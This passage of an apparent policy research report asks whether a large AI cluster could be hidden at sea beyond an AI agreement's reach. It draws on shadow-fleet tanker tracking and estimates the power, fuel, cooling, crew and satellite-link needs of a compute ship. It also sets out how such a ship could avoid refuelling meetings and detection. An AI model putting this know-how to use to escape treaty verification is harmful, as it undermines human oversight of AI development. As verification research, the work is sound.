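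A monthly count misses many ships because a tanker can take two months or more to sail from the Baltic to India and back. In June 2026, KSE Institute counted 176 active shadow tankers, of which 129 were on the EU list and 47 were not (Pavytska, Kravtsev and Petrenko, 2026, *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker July 2026*). About 500 other ships on the EU list were not in that month's count.

Some totals also cover more than tankers. Ukraine's military intelligence service lists 1,488 vessels in War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, including ships that carry weapons or stolen Ukrainian produce, so its total is close to TankerTrackers.com's only by coincidence. S&P Global (2025) uses the widest definition, counting 3,154 ships that had carried Russian oil since December 2022. These ships make up 48 percent of the world's oil tankers above S&P Global's size limit, and many of them had nothing to hide.

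Every ship on a sanctions list has a name and an IMO number, so the lists mostly count ships that somebody has already identified. None of these figures measures how many ships are hidden.

### Recognising the hull

A ship's name and radio number are easy to change, but changing the shape of a 300-metre hull takes a shipyard, so trackers collect pictures. The BBC reports that TankerTrackers.com combines satellite images and AIS data with photographs from shore. The best places to take these photographs are ports, canals and narrow straits, where ships pass slowly and close to land. A photographer with a long lens can often read the IMO number. If the crew has painted it over, the picture still shows the funnel, the accommodation block, the cranes and the pattern of rust and repairs.

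An analyst can compare a tanker's deck in a satellite image with dated images of known ships. Most tankers have pipe connections near the middle, cranes to lift the hoses, pipes along the centreline and an accommodation block at the stern, and the analyst can measure how far each feature is from the bow. In an image with 1.5-metre pixels, a 333-metre tanker is 222 pixels long. If the pipe connections are 160 metres from the bow in one image and 168 metres in another, the difference is about five pixels. That is too large to be a measuring error in a clear picture, so the images show two different ships, whatever their transponders broadcast.

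A match proves less than a mismatch because shipyards build tankers in series, and sister ships can have almost identical decks. An analyst who finds a match has to rule out the sisters by locating them elsewhere, or find a mark that only one of the ships has, such as a patch of new paint.

Draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, shows whether a tanker has loaded. Crews type their draught into AIS by hand, so they can lie about it, but a photograph shows how much of the hull is above water. A very large crude carrier (VLCC), the type that carries about 2 million barrels, is some 330 metres long and 60 metres wide. Its outline at the waterline covers about 18,000 square metres, so each extra metre of draught means roughly 18,000 tonnes of extra weight. Two million barrels of crude weigh about 270,000 tonnes. The ship pumps out perhaps 90,000 tonnes of ballast water as it loads,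 which leaves a net gain of 180,000 tonnes:

180,000 ÷ 18,000 = 10 metres.

If a very large crude carrier (VLCC) disappears from tracking while riding high in the water and reappears sitting 10 metres deeper, it has loaded oil in between. Analysts can then look for terminals and other tankers it had time to reach. This wouldn't work on a compute ship, which takes on no cargo of that weight.

### Following the oil

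In a ship-to-ship transfer, crews pump oil from one tanker to another at sea. The two ships have to lie side by side for many hours, and often for more than a day if one is a very large crude carrier (VLCC). Analysts search AIS data for two tankers that stay within a few hundred metres of each other while barely moving. If one of them isn't transmitting, the other's track still shows a tanker that drifted for a day in an area known for transfers, and a satellite image may show the second ship. After the transfer, the tanker that delivered the oil should sit higher in the water, and the one that received it should sit lower.

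Windward's figures for September 2026 show why trackers look for ship-to-ship transfers. FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026) reports that 33 Russian cargoes, holding 11.6 million of the 142.7 million barrels shipped that month, went through at least one transfer. Five very large crude carriers (VLCCs) carried Russian crude without having loaded at a Russian terminal, so someone who watched only the terminals would have missed them. S&P Global found a similar pattern among tankers that are not tied to one sanctioned country. They carried 2.24 million barrels a day in the first half of 2025 and loaded slightly less than half of it directly from sanctioned countries.

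The method fails more often when oil passes through a long chain of transfers. Michelle Wiese Bockmann of Windward told the BBC that China imported 1.8 million barrels a day of sanctioned Iranian crude in 2025 and that "none of it was traced", because the oil had passed through four or five tankers. Each transfer adds another chance of error, so if analysts matched each one correctly 80 percent of the time, they would follow a cargo through all four transfers between five tankers only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). They can still estimate the total volume, since that doesn't require knowing which barrel went where.

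Comparing total oil exports with the number of tankers can also reveal that a ship is missing. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service counted 123 tankers leaving Russian ports with oil in November 2025, when exports came to 101.8 million barrels (*Activity of the rf's «Shadow Fleet»*, 2025). The average is about 830,000 barrels per tanker, a normal load for the medium-sized and large tankers that use these ports. If the service had counted only 60 tankers, the average would have been 1.7 million barrels, more than most of them can hold, and it would have known that it had missed ships or voyages. The check needs an export figure from a separate source, such as pipeline flows or storage tank levels, and it doesn't identify the missing ship.

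### Following the paperwork

A merchant ship has a registered owner, a manager, an insurer and a flag, and each leaves records. Shadow-fleet operators often use a separate shell company to own each ship, so investigators look for links between the companies.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped tanker ownership in *Oil and Water* (2025), which describes a single corporate network in China that appears to control more than 50 supertankers, perhaps a tenth of the world's dark fleet. Sayari, a company that sells corporate data, linked a group of tankers through their former safety manager, Wanta Shipping, which had managed at least 22 crude tankers. Wanta's office was in the same Dubai tower as another company under investigation. A shared manager is better evidence of a link than a shared office tower, which is weak evidence by itself because hundreds of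 companies may rent space there.

Operators also change the paperwork. After the United Kingdom sanctioned the Turkish ship manager Beks Gemi, the manager moved some of its ships to another Turkish company not on any sanctions list. Kharon, which also sells such investigations, found that close affiliates, and possibly relatives, ran both companies.

Insurance is another way to trace these ships, because ports and coastal states ask for proof of it. In October 2026, 78 shadow tankers had Russian insurance, and governments had sanctioned 70 of them, according to KSE Institute. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) describes a round of sanctions listings that November aimed at the companies behind the ships.

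Much of the ship-tracking data is sold commercially. Woon and Ong (2025), in *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet*, tested Seasearcher, a subscription service designed for traders and insurers, and concluded that coastal states could use it to watch dark-fleet tankers.

Identifying a ship doesn't guarantee finding anyone responsible for it. The *Caroline Bezengi*, built in 2001, ran aground on an island off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude aboard. Its registered owner had already dissolved, its flag state had suspended the registry for fraud, and no insurer came forward to pay for a cleanup that might cost $200 million to $500 million, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026).

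### New flags and dead ships' numbers

Most shadow tankers keep their own IMO number when they change name or flag, so anyone who looks up the number can connect the old identity with the new one. Between December 2025 and October 2026, 41 tankers carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. KSE Institute traced 20 of them to the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone and found that 12 had since changed flag again, mostly to Russia's. Forty of the 41 had been sanctioned by at least one government, so the new flag concealed very little.

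Some tankers claim a flag that no country gave them. An investigator can expose a false flag by asking the country concerned or checking IMO's ship database. At the end of 2025, about 285 tankers worldwide were broadcasting a flag from a fraudulent or unknown registry, according to Windward figures in Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise*. Of the ships using fraudulent registries, 91 percent were already under Western sanctions.

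False flagging has since declined in the Russian trade. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) counts 40 falsely flagged shadow vessels at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of shadow tankers delivering oil under Russia's own flag rose from 20 to 62, and their share of the shadow fleet's deliveries rose from 6 to 47 percent. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that cooperative registries had stopped accepting these ships and that detentions had made false flags riskier. Russia fell back on its own register, even though it had benefited from keeping its distance from the ships. A government with a compute ship might use its own flag sooner, because a ship protected by its flag state has less need of a false identity.

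The more serious deception is to use another ship's IMO number. Trackers call a tanker a zombie ship if it uses the number of a scrapped or inactive vessel. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) reports that 46 scrapped tankers' numbers were in active use in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier. Banks, insurers and port authorities often screen ships by IMO number, so a ship with a clean number passes an automatic check.

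Someone who checks a ship that is using a scrapped ship's number can catch it in several ways. Scrapyard records show that the ship the number belonged to no longer exists. The hull may have the wrong length or deck layout. The number may also have been silent for months before reappearing in another part of the world under a new name and flag. RUSI's *Russian 'zombie' tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026) notes that a tanker under US sanctions was recognised in the Channel in January 2026 while broadcasting the number of a scrapped or deregistered ship.

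Stealing the identity of a working ship takes more effort and can do more harm. Someone impersonated the VLCC *Kallista* over AIS and forged registry certificates and shipping documents in its name. According to Lloyd's List, this may have led the United States to accuse the real *Kallista* of carrying 4 million barrels of Iranian oil. The real ship's owner can show where the ship was, but only after hearing of the accusation. Governments enforcing an AI agreement would also risk accusing the wrong ship.

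### The *Gale*, which a sailor reported

The United States sanctioned the tanker *Gale* in 2025 for its part in exporting Iranian oil. The ship then took the name *Sea Shell* and a stolen IMO number, and later became the *Beeta*.

On 26 January 2026, a man aboard the *Beeta* near Singapore emailed the Mumbai office of the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body for seafarers. He wrote that the crew had not been paid and that provisions were running low. He had also discovered that the ship was really the *Gale*, and he copied the email to sanctions authorities in several countries.

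The BBC obtained two screenshots from that day. One shows the ship east of Singapore, where it was. The other, from five minutes later, falsely shows it off Gujarat, India, about 2,800 miles away. A simple speed check on the broadcasts should catch such a jump. Five days later, on 31 January, the *Gale* took on Iranian oil from another sanctioned tanker about 150 miles east of Singapore. TankerTrackers.com identified the transfer, and the analytics company Kpler confirmed the links between the three names.

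It is less clear when the *Gale* disappeared. According to OpenSanctions' *GALE*, an entry in a public database, the ship carried more than 2 million barrels of Iranian crude in September 2025. If analysts knew at the time which ship had carried that cargo, it was unidentified for at most about five months before the email. The period may have been much shorter, because Kpler could have identified the ship before the sailor did. The BBC could not establish who owned it.

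The case matters for any ship that has to hide for months, because people aboard can identify it. Sailors on these tankers usually sign on for six to nine months. In another case, seven men boarded and took over the *Gulf Sky* in July 2020, when it was at the centre of an international legal dispute. The ship vanished, and its 28-man crew later explained what had happened, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Has the mystery of the vanished tanker Gulf Sky been solved?*). A government could pay and feed its crew better than the *Gale*'s operators did, which would remove one motive for talking.

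### The *Koen*, which came back as a scrapped ship

The US Treasury sanctioned the *Koen*, a refined-products tanker, in January 2025. Its AIS record then has a gap of several months. In July 2025 the ship broadcast its own IMO number for the last time, along with an MMSI linked to a fraudulent registry that used Benin's name.

By November 2025, Lloyd's List had found the *Koen* using the number of the *Rada*, a shadow-fleet tanker that went for scrap in November 2024. The *Koen* was therefore publicly identified under the false number at most four months after its last broadcast under its own. Including the earlier gap, the public could not follow the ship for a longer period, except during a brief reappearance in July.

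The *Rada*'s number had already reappeared in April 2025, on a ship broadcasting the name *Brave M*, three months before the *Koen* last sent its own number. Either the *Koen* switched back and forth between identities or two ships used the *Rada*'s number in turn. The first *Brave M* broadcasts claimed the flag of Guyana and later ones that of the Comoros, while IMO's database lists the flag as unknown. An analyst who checked the number against the *Rada*'s fate would have known in April that something was wrong, but would still have needed to work out which ship was sending it.

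### The *Marinera*, which changed its name during a chase

In December 2025, US forces tried to stop the *Bella 1*, a very large crude carrier wanted for carrying sanctioned oil from Venezuela and Iran. It fled, and a US coastguard vessel chased it across the North Atlantic for two weeks. On the way it changed its name to *Marinera* and replaced its claimed Guyanese flag with a Russian one. Russia approved the registration without inspecting the ship, according to *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, from the American think tank CSIS. US forces seized the ship between Iceland and the United Kingdom on 7 January 2026.

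The new name may have been meant to give the ship Russia's protection, but it could not hide the ship from pursuers who already had it in sight. The crew of a patrol vessel or aircraft that is following a ship no longer needs AIS to track it, and can watch the name change. But a government has to commit a vessel for as long as the chase lasts, which it can do for a few ships but not for hundreds.

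US authorities moored the seized tanker in the Moray Firth in Scotland. It later left, and the BBC's verification team found it in the Gulf of Mexico under another identity (*Seized oil tanker reappears with new identity after leaving Scottish waters*).

Another tanker shows how far public knowledge can lag behind a government's. According to the BBC, the *Skipper* had been under US sanctions since 2022, when its name was *Adisa*, and it claimed a Guyanese flag that Guyana said it had never granted. The US Coast Guard boarded it on 10 December 2025. *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), which the environmental monitoring group SkyTruth published only after the boarding, reported that the ship had broadcast false positions three times in 2025.

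### The Gulf in 2026 and Kpler's daily images

The fighting around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 made tankers there harder to follow, because honest crews switched off AIS for safety and jamming shifted other ships' reported positions. That March, a ship in the strait broadcast the identity of the *Jamal*, a liquefied natural gas carrier that had gone for scrap the year before. Exposing the false identity didn't reveal where the ship had come from. The National (2026) quotes an analyst who presumed the ship had sailed from an Iranian port, but his company had no AIS signal to prove it.

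A photograph can at least show whether a ship broadcasting a gas carrier's number is a gas carrier, because gas carriers have tall tank covers and oil tankers have flat decks. Photographs also kept revealing ship-to-ship transfers. One taken by an Airbus satellite on 9 June 2026 shows ships side by side off Sohar, Oman.

On 20 October 2026, Kpler announced an agreement to add daily images from Airbus's SPOT satellites to its AIS data. The images have 1.5-metre resolution and cover a strip 60 kilometres wide, and software will pick out ships at sea and in port. Kpler wants to distinguish crews who fake their positions from those whose receivers are affected by interference (Schuler, 2026, *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*). The companies gave no date for the full service.

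The images are sharp enough to compare the larger features on deck. A 60-kilometre square covers 3,600 square kilometres, so it would take about 16 squares to cover the area a 12-knot ship could reach in six hours of silence. It would take about 250 to cover the area the ship could reach in a day, and about 100,000 to cover the whole ocean. The service will therefore probably be most useful at terminals, anchorages and straits, where Kpler already knows that tankers gather.

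### Why a compute ship could be harder to follow

Tankers have to keep returning to places that analysts watch. Every cargo starts at an oil terminal and ends at a refinery or storage site, and there are few enough of these to photograph regularly. A tanker that vanishes in mid-ocean will probably have to return to one of them within weeks. A compute ship needs fuel but delivers no cargo, so it has no reason to visit any particular port.

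Tanker operators also don't need to stay hidden for long. Wickenden found that tankers under sanctions carried 60 percent of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. Their names and numbers were public, and buyers took the oil anyway. The *Turba*, one of the two tankers that Bloomberg's reporters saw side by side in Greece, regularly sailed through European waters although no port inspector had examined it since 2010, according to *Shipping's Dark Fleet* (Lloyd's List Intelligence, 2026). So the large number of shadow tankers at sea is weak evidence of how well ships can hide, because most of them have been found and nobody has stopped them.

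Trackers have used commercial data to identify hundreds of large ships, which should worry anyone planning to hide a compute ship. But an operator who loses little by being identified won't do much to avoid it. A government would try harder if it expected the identification of its compute ship to bring down an international agreement.

The known cases also come from ships that somebody caught. Suppose ten tankers take false identities on 1 January. Analysts expose six of them after two months each, and four are still hidden at the end of the year. The press will have six cases to report, with an average of two months in hiding. The average for all ten is already at least

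(6 × 2 + 4 × 12) ÷ 10 = 6 months,

and it will keep rising. The *Gale* and the *Koen* belong with the six in this example, so the four or five months in their cases can't serve as an upper limit. There may be a smaller bias in the other direction, because journalists are less likely to write about a disguise that fails within a day.

There is only limited evidence of how many ships remain unidentified. Douglas Maritime Research quotes an analysis of 29 tankers that were falsely using the flag of Tonga or the Cook Islands. Governments had sanctioned 21 of them, and two of the 29 were broadcasting invalid numbers, which made their identities harder to check. That small share may not hold for tankers in general, because the analysis covered only ones that analysts had already noticed.

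The sanctions lists keep growing, but a new entry doesn't always mean that someone has found a hidden ship. Ukraine's military intelligence service named 20 more vessels in October 2026, including the *Portovyy*, a gas storage ship whose owner and location were not secret. FleetLeaks' *Ukraine Uncovers Russian Shadow Fleet Expansion* (2026) reports that the ship had stayed in the Gulf of Finland from November 2021 until it left for China in August 2026.

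Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and trackers could try it on zombie ships. If one company has found 40 of them, another has found 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 50 different ships, so about ten would be missing from both. That estimate is too low because it assumes that the companies search independently. They buy similar AIS data, photograph the same anchorages and read each other's reports, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would. The estimate also leaves out any ship that avoids every place where either company looks.

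## What a ship needs to carry and run a large AI cluster

No one is publicly known to have run a large AI cluster at sea. Shipbuilders have designed floating data centres, but nearly all of them would stay in sheltered water and get their electricity and data from land. A compute ship that had to stay hidden would need its own generators, fuel and satellite link, all of which already exist at the necessary size. The important questions for a searcher are how big the ship would have to be and how often it would have to meet other ships.

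### The floating data centres of 2026

No large floating data centre was operating anywhere at the end of November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026) quotes. The main projects had got this far by early December:

| Project | Capacity | Status | Connection to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Heavy Industries, Texas | Two units of 50 MW | Basic design nearly complete, no order | Riverbank and local grid |
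| Samsung Heavy Industries, larger design | 200 MW | Approval in principle | No site announced |
| Seatrium barge | 30 MW | Approval in principle | Jetty |
| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines ship conversion | 20 to 73 MW | Memoranda and feasibility studies | Port mooring and data cables |
| NYK port concept | Not disclosed | Concept | Quay |
| NYK demonstration, Yokohama | Not disclosed | Afloat and running | Pier, but with its own solar power |
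| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | 0.03 MW | Built, not yet at sea | None |

An approval in principle means that a classification society, which checks ships against technical standards, has reviewed a concept and found no fundamental obstacle. It is an early step and doesn't certify a finished design. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) gave one to Samsung's 200 MW design in August 2026 (ABS, 2026). The 50 MW design had received one earlier that year, and ABS has now agreed to review it in detail. *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026) describes the 50 MW design as approved, but ABS reports only an approval in principle.

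Samsung, a South Korean shipbuilder, is probably the closest to building a large floating data center. It signed an engineering contract in August with the American developer behind the Texas project, Mousterian Corporation (2026), and hopes to have the units running in 2028. But Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) reports that Mousterian has to find a tenant before it can place an order. Samsung is designing the units for rivers and water behind breakwaters, so they would not suit the open ocean.

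Seatrium, a Singaporean engineering company, has proposed a barge without an engine that would carry six 5 MW modules, according to Bureau Veritas (2026), the classification society that reviewed the concept. MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium’s 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026) mentions "embedded power generation", so the barge might be able to run without a grid connection, though it would still sit at a jetty.

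The plans of Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, are closer to a compute ship because they start with an ordinary second-hand vessel. MOL has signed a memorandum with Kinetics, part of the Turkish floating-power company Karpowership. *MOL, Karpowership’s Kinetics join forces on ‘world’s first’ integrated floating data center* describes a ship 120 metres long and 21.2 metres wide, with a gross tonnage of 9,731. According to TechRadar's *Remember the doomed AI nation ship?*, a separate power ship could supply the electricity, and submarine cables would carry the data. MOL has also signed a memorandum with Hitachi (2026), which expects a conversion to take about a year and operations to begin in 2027 or later.

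Partners of NYK, another Japanese shipping company, began testing a floating containerised data centre at Yokohama's Osanbashi Pier on 25 March 2026, using solar panels and batteries, according to TaiyangNews' *Asia Pacific Solar PV News Snippets*. The float measures only 25 by 80 metres, according to NYK's *Parties Sign MoU to Realize Offshore Floating Green Data Center* (2025). NYK's group now wants to put larger data centres beside existing quays. It regards access, communications and independent power as unsolved problems farther offshore, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026).

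The barge with 10,000 H100s that Del Complex announced in 2023 was never a real plan. Del Complex, which calls itself an "alternate reality corporation", said the barge would operate in international waters, beyond the reach of AI regulation. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* traced the pictures of the barge to photographs of a real floating power plant.

The commercial projects are weak evidence that a self-sufficient ship would be impractical. Their developers want to be near land because grid electricity is usually cheaper than burning oil and paying customers need fast connections. A government hiding a cluster could accept higher costs and might have no outside customers.

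### How many chips 10, 50 and 150 megawatts can run

Power limits a cluster at sea more tightly than space does. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which went on sale in 2025, draws around 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Network switches and storage bring this to about 2 kilowatts. Cooling adds little, because seawater can replace most of the refrigeration. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Computing at Sea*, estimate that a floating data centre uses 1.05 to 1.15 times as much electricity as its computers do. Taking 1.1 gives

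2 kW × 1.1 = 2.2 kW per chip.

Each of these chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so one H100-equivalent needs 0.88 kW. The smaller cluster considered here, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 9 MW, and the larger one, with 100,000, would need about 88 MW.

| Total power | 10 MW | 50 MW | 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4,500 | 23,000 | 68,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 11,000 | 57,000 | 170,000 |
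| Racks | 63 | 316 | 947 |
| Fuel per day | 44 tonnes | 222 tonnes | 666 tonnes |
| Fuel per 30 days | 1,330 tonnes | 6,660 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| Fuel per 90 days | 4,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |

These figures depend on the chips. An operator with only smuggled H100s would need about 1.5 kW for each, so 10 MW would run only 6,500 of them. Chips released after Blackwell Ultra should do better than the table shows.

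The computers would fit easily into a large ship. At a generous 10 square metres per rack, including space for aisles, pumps and electrical equipment, the 150 MW cluster would take up about 9,500 square metres. A typical car carrier has 54,000 square metres of floor space, according to Hitachi. The racks would weigh about 1,500 tonnes, a light load for a ship of that size. Even the 120-metre ship in MOL's plan could carry around 80,000 H100-equivalents at its full 73 MW, though another ship or the shore would supply the power.

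### Fuel, and how long a big hull could postpone a delivery

Large diesel engines of the kind that generate electricity on ships burn about 185 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour. For a 100 MW cluster running all day, that comes to

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.185 kg ≈ 444,000 kg,

or about 444 tonnes a day and 13,300 tonnes a month. Generating this much power afloat is not new. The biggest cruise ships have roughly 70 to 100 MW of engines, and Karpowership's largest power ship can generate about 470 MW.

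A small refuelling tanker might deliver 5,000 tonnes of fuel at a time. The 10 MW ship would need a delivery of that size every 16 weeks, the 50 MW ship about every three weeks, and the 150 MW ship about every week. A medium-sized product tanker carrying 40,000 tonnes could keep the 150 MW ship running for two months. Each delivery would be a ship-to-ship transfer, which trackers already look for.

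An operator could avoid these meetings by loading all the fuel before departure. A very large crude carrier holds about 270,000 tonnes of oil. At the rates in the table, that could generate 150 MW for 405 days, 50 MW for more than three years or 10 MW for more than 16 years. Machinery and computers would take up some of the tank space, but a 90-day run at 150 MW needs only 60,000 tonnes, so the ship could start with its tanks less than a quarter full and complete the run without a delivery.

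This makes fuel a less reliable clue than it seems from the daily figures. A searcher watching for a refuelling tanker might not see one during the whole training run. But the need for fuel limits which ships are suitable. A ship the size of MOL's could carry perhaps 8,000 tonnes, enough for 36 days at 50 MW, so it would have to refuel twice in 90 days. Hiding a 150 MW cluster for that long without refuelling would take a ship at least as big as a medium-sized tanker. Loading the 60,000 tonnes of oil it needs would look normal for such a tanker but very odd for a car carrier.

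Cost is unlikely to stop anyone. Even at $1,000 a tonne, fuel for 90 days at 150 MW would cost $60 million. The 68,000 chips would cost $2.7 billion, at roughly $40,000 each including servers. Chin and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built platform would cost $15 million to $25 million per 10 MW, or $225 million to $375 million for 150 MW.

Keeping the power steady is harder than generating enough of it. In a training job, thousands of chips may pause together while they save their progress or wait for data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 language models, reports that such pauses could instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. A national grid can usually absorb that, but a ship's generators could trip. The ship would need large batteries or software that keeps idle chips busy with useless calculations, both of which are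 available.

### Power without oil

A nuclear reactor would remove the need for fuel deliveries. Russia's floating nuclear power station, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, has supplied the Arctic town of Pevek since 2019 and can generate about 70 MW, enough to run about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Few countries could build such a ship, and other governments would probably take an interest in any reactor that put to sea. Voltgrid News reports that Samsung is considering small reactors or fuel cells for self-powered data centres in the long term.

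Solar and wave power provide much less. Solar panels covering the entire deck of a very large crude carrier, about 20,000 square metres, would generate around 0.8 MW on average.

Panthalassa, an Oregon company, is trying to power AI chips with waves. It has raised more than $300 million and unveiled a factory in Washington state in November, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). Its latest prototype, Ocean-3, is 52 metres long and has no engine, anchor or cable. Waves push seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water then drives a turbine, as in a hydroelectric dam. Its output is about 30 kilowatts, enough for 13 Blackwell Ultra chips, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. Panthalassa plans a 200-kilowatt commercial version for 2027, and it would take 50 of those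 to generate 10 megawatts.

Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, is aiming for 500 kilowatts per unit, although the one it tested at sea for 13 months produced about 10. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal the units would be so low in the water that "they would basically be invisible", though he was talking about the view from land. A group of these units could still be harder for a satellite to pick out than a tanker, but each would hold only a few hundred chips and would have to exchange data with the others by radio or satellite. These limits rule out most ways of training one large model across them, as explained below.

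The electricity could also come from fixed generators, such as offshore wind turbines. In May 2026, China began operating an undersea data centre off Shanghai that takes its power directly from such turbines, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). A compute barge beside a wind farm could presumably do the same, using no fuel but unable to move.

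### Cooling water

Almost all the electricity that a cluster uses ends up as heat, and a ship would put most of that heat into the sea. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4.1 megajoules, so the necessary flow in cubic metres per second is

power in megawatts ÷ (4.1 × temperature rise).

For 100 MW and a rise of 5 °C, the required flow of cooling water is 100 ÷ 20.5, or about 4.9 cubic metres a second. Chin and colleagues assume that 85 to 90 percent of the power reaches the cooling water, which would make the flow slightly smaller.

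The generators add to it. Burning 185 grams of fuel releases about 2.2 kilowatt-hours of energy, of which one becomes electricity. More than half of the remainder leaves through the funnel, and roughly 0.5 kilowatt-hours goes into the engines' cooling water. A ship that makes its own power therefore needs about one and a half times the flow:

| Total power | Flow for the computers | Flow with generators |
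|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.5 m³/s | 0.7 m³/s |
| 50 MW | 2.4 m³/s | 3.7 m³/s |
| 150 MW | 7.3 m³/s | 11 m³/s |

The main cargo pumps of a very large crude carrier can together move about 4 cubic metres a second, so these flows are large but not extraordinary. A shipyard would have to cut bigger openings in the hull for the intakes and outlets, and the crew would have to stop barnacles and jellyfish from blocking them. Liquid-cooled racks can use coolant at up to about 45 °C, so even a tropical sea at 30 °C is cold enough.

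A crew could halve the flow by letting the water warm by 10 °C, but the hotter discharge might be easier to detect from above.

### Repairs, spare parts and crew

Large clusters break down often. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in a data centre on land and reported 419 unexpected stoppages in one 54-day period, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, including 148 to faulty chips and 72 to faulty chip memory.

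If a ship's chips caused interruptions at the same rate, the 10 MW cluster would stop about twice a day, the 50 MW cluster 11 times and the 150 MW cluster 32 times. The software regularly saves the model's progress, so after an interruption it can drop the faulty machine and restart from the last save. Meta's cluster needed significant intervention from staff only three times, and it still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

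More recent results are better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips at the Chinese company behind TikTok. The job made progress 97 percent of the time. The smallest compute ship would need to run a job of about that size and length, although this one also ran on land.

The Llama 3 figures also give a rough idea of the spare parts needed. If every one of the 220 chip and memory faults had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced 1.3 percent of its chips in 54 days, or 2.2 percent in 90 days at the same rate. That assumption is pessimistic, because restarting a machine often clears the fault. For the 150 MW ship, 2.2 percent is about 1,500 chips, or 21 racks. The operator could install that many extra racks before departure and switch them on as others failed. Cables, pumps and power supplies would also fail, but spares for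 those take up little room.

It is less clear how salt, vibration and rolling would affect the failure rate. The Yokohama project is testing salt and vibration, but in a harbour. Sealing the computers off from the sea air should help. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule on the seabed off Orkney for 26 months, with nobody inside to repair them. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land, according to Chin and colleagues. The capsule lay still, though, and held ordinary servers, which run much cooler than AI racks. Nobody has published a test on a ship in a storm, where conditions would be harsher.

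Chin and colleagues expect offshore data centres to have no permanent crew, only occasional visits from technicians. Each visit to a compute ship would involve another boat or helicopter, so keeping people aboard would attract less attention. A large merchant ship normally has 20 to 25 crew. Ten or so generators might require another five to ten engineers, and tending the computers around the clock might take perhaps 10 to 20 technicians. The total might be around 40 to 50 people for the 150 MW ship and fewer for the smaller ones.

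Everyone aboard could stay for the whole 90-day run, which is well within a normal tanker crew contract, and storing their food would be no problem. Engines of this size typically run for more than 10,000 hours between major overhauls, and 90 days is 2,160 hours. With one spare generator, the engineers could do routine maintenance without stopping the cluster.

### What can run over a thin satellite link

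The computers aboard need extremely fast connections to one another, but the ship may need hardly any connection to land. Suppose it has a satellite link of 100 megabits a second in each direction, about as fast as a good home connection.

**Training one model aboard.** The ship can load the training text in port. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At four bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which would take 56 days to send over the link but fit on a handful of drives. Once training starts, the ship needs no link if its technicians can run the job themselves. The finished model is much smaller than the training text. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which the link could send in 18 hours or someone could carry ashore on a pocket-sized drive.

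Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and having its attempts scored, works nearly as well if the tasks run on the ship's own computers. So do AI agents that write code or do research using files stored aboard, because their instructions and results are mostly text. An agent that has to browse the web or operate outside systems would need a steadier connection.

**Serving the public** is more demanding. If each of the 4,500 chips on the 10 MW ship produced 2,000 tokens a second, their combined output would be about 290 megabits a second, and users would also upload documents and pictures. Several satellite terminals could handle that much text, but video would need far more capacity. Public customers would also create a constant stream of traffic to and from the ship, making it harder to keep secret.

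**Training one model across several ships** is the hardest case. In the usual method, all the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. For the 405-billion-parameter model, each ship would have to send up to 810 gigabytes every time. With a step every 10 seconds, that requires

810 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 650 gigabits a second,

about 6,500 times what the link can carry.

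Newer methods let sites exchange data less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, from 2023, lets them take 500 training steps between exchanges. If the ships did this and compressed each correction to four bits, they would have to send about 200 gigabytes every 83 minutes, or roughly 325 megabits a second, which a few satellite terminals could handle. The original DiLoCo experiments used models about a thousand times smaller, so it is uncertain how well a secret project could use it on a model of this size.

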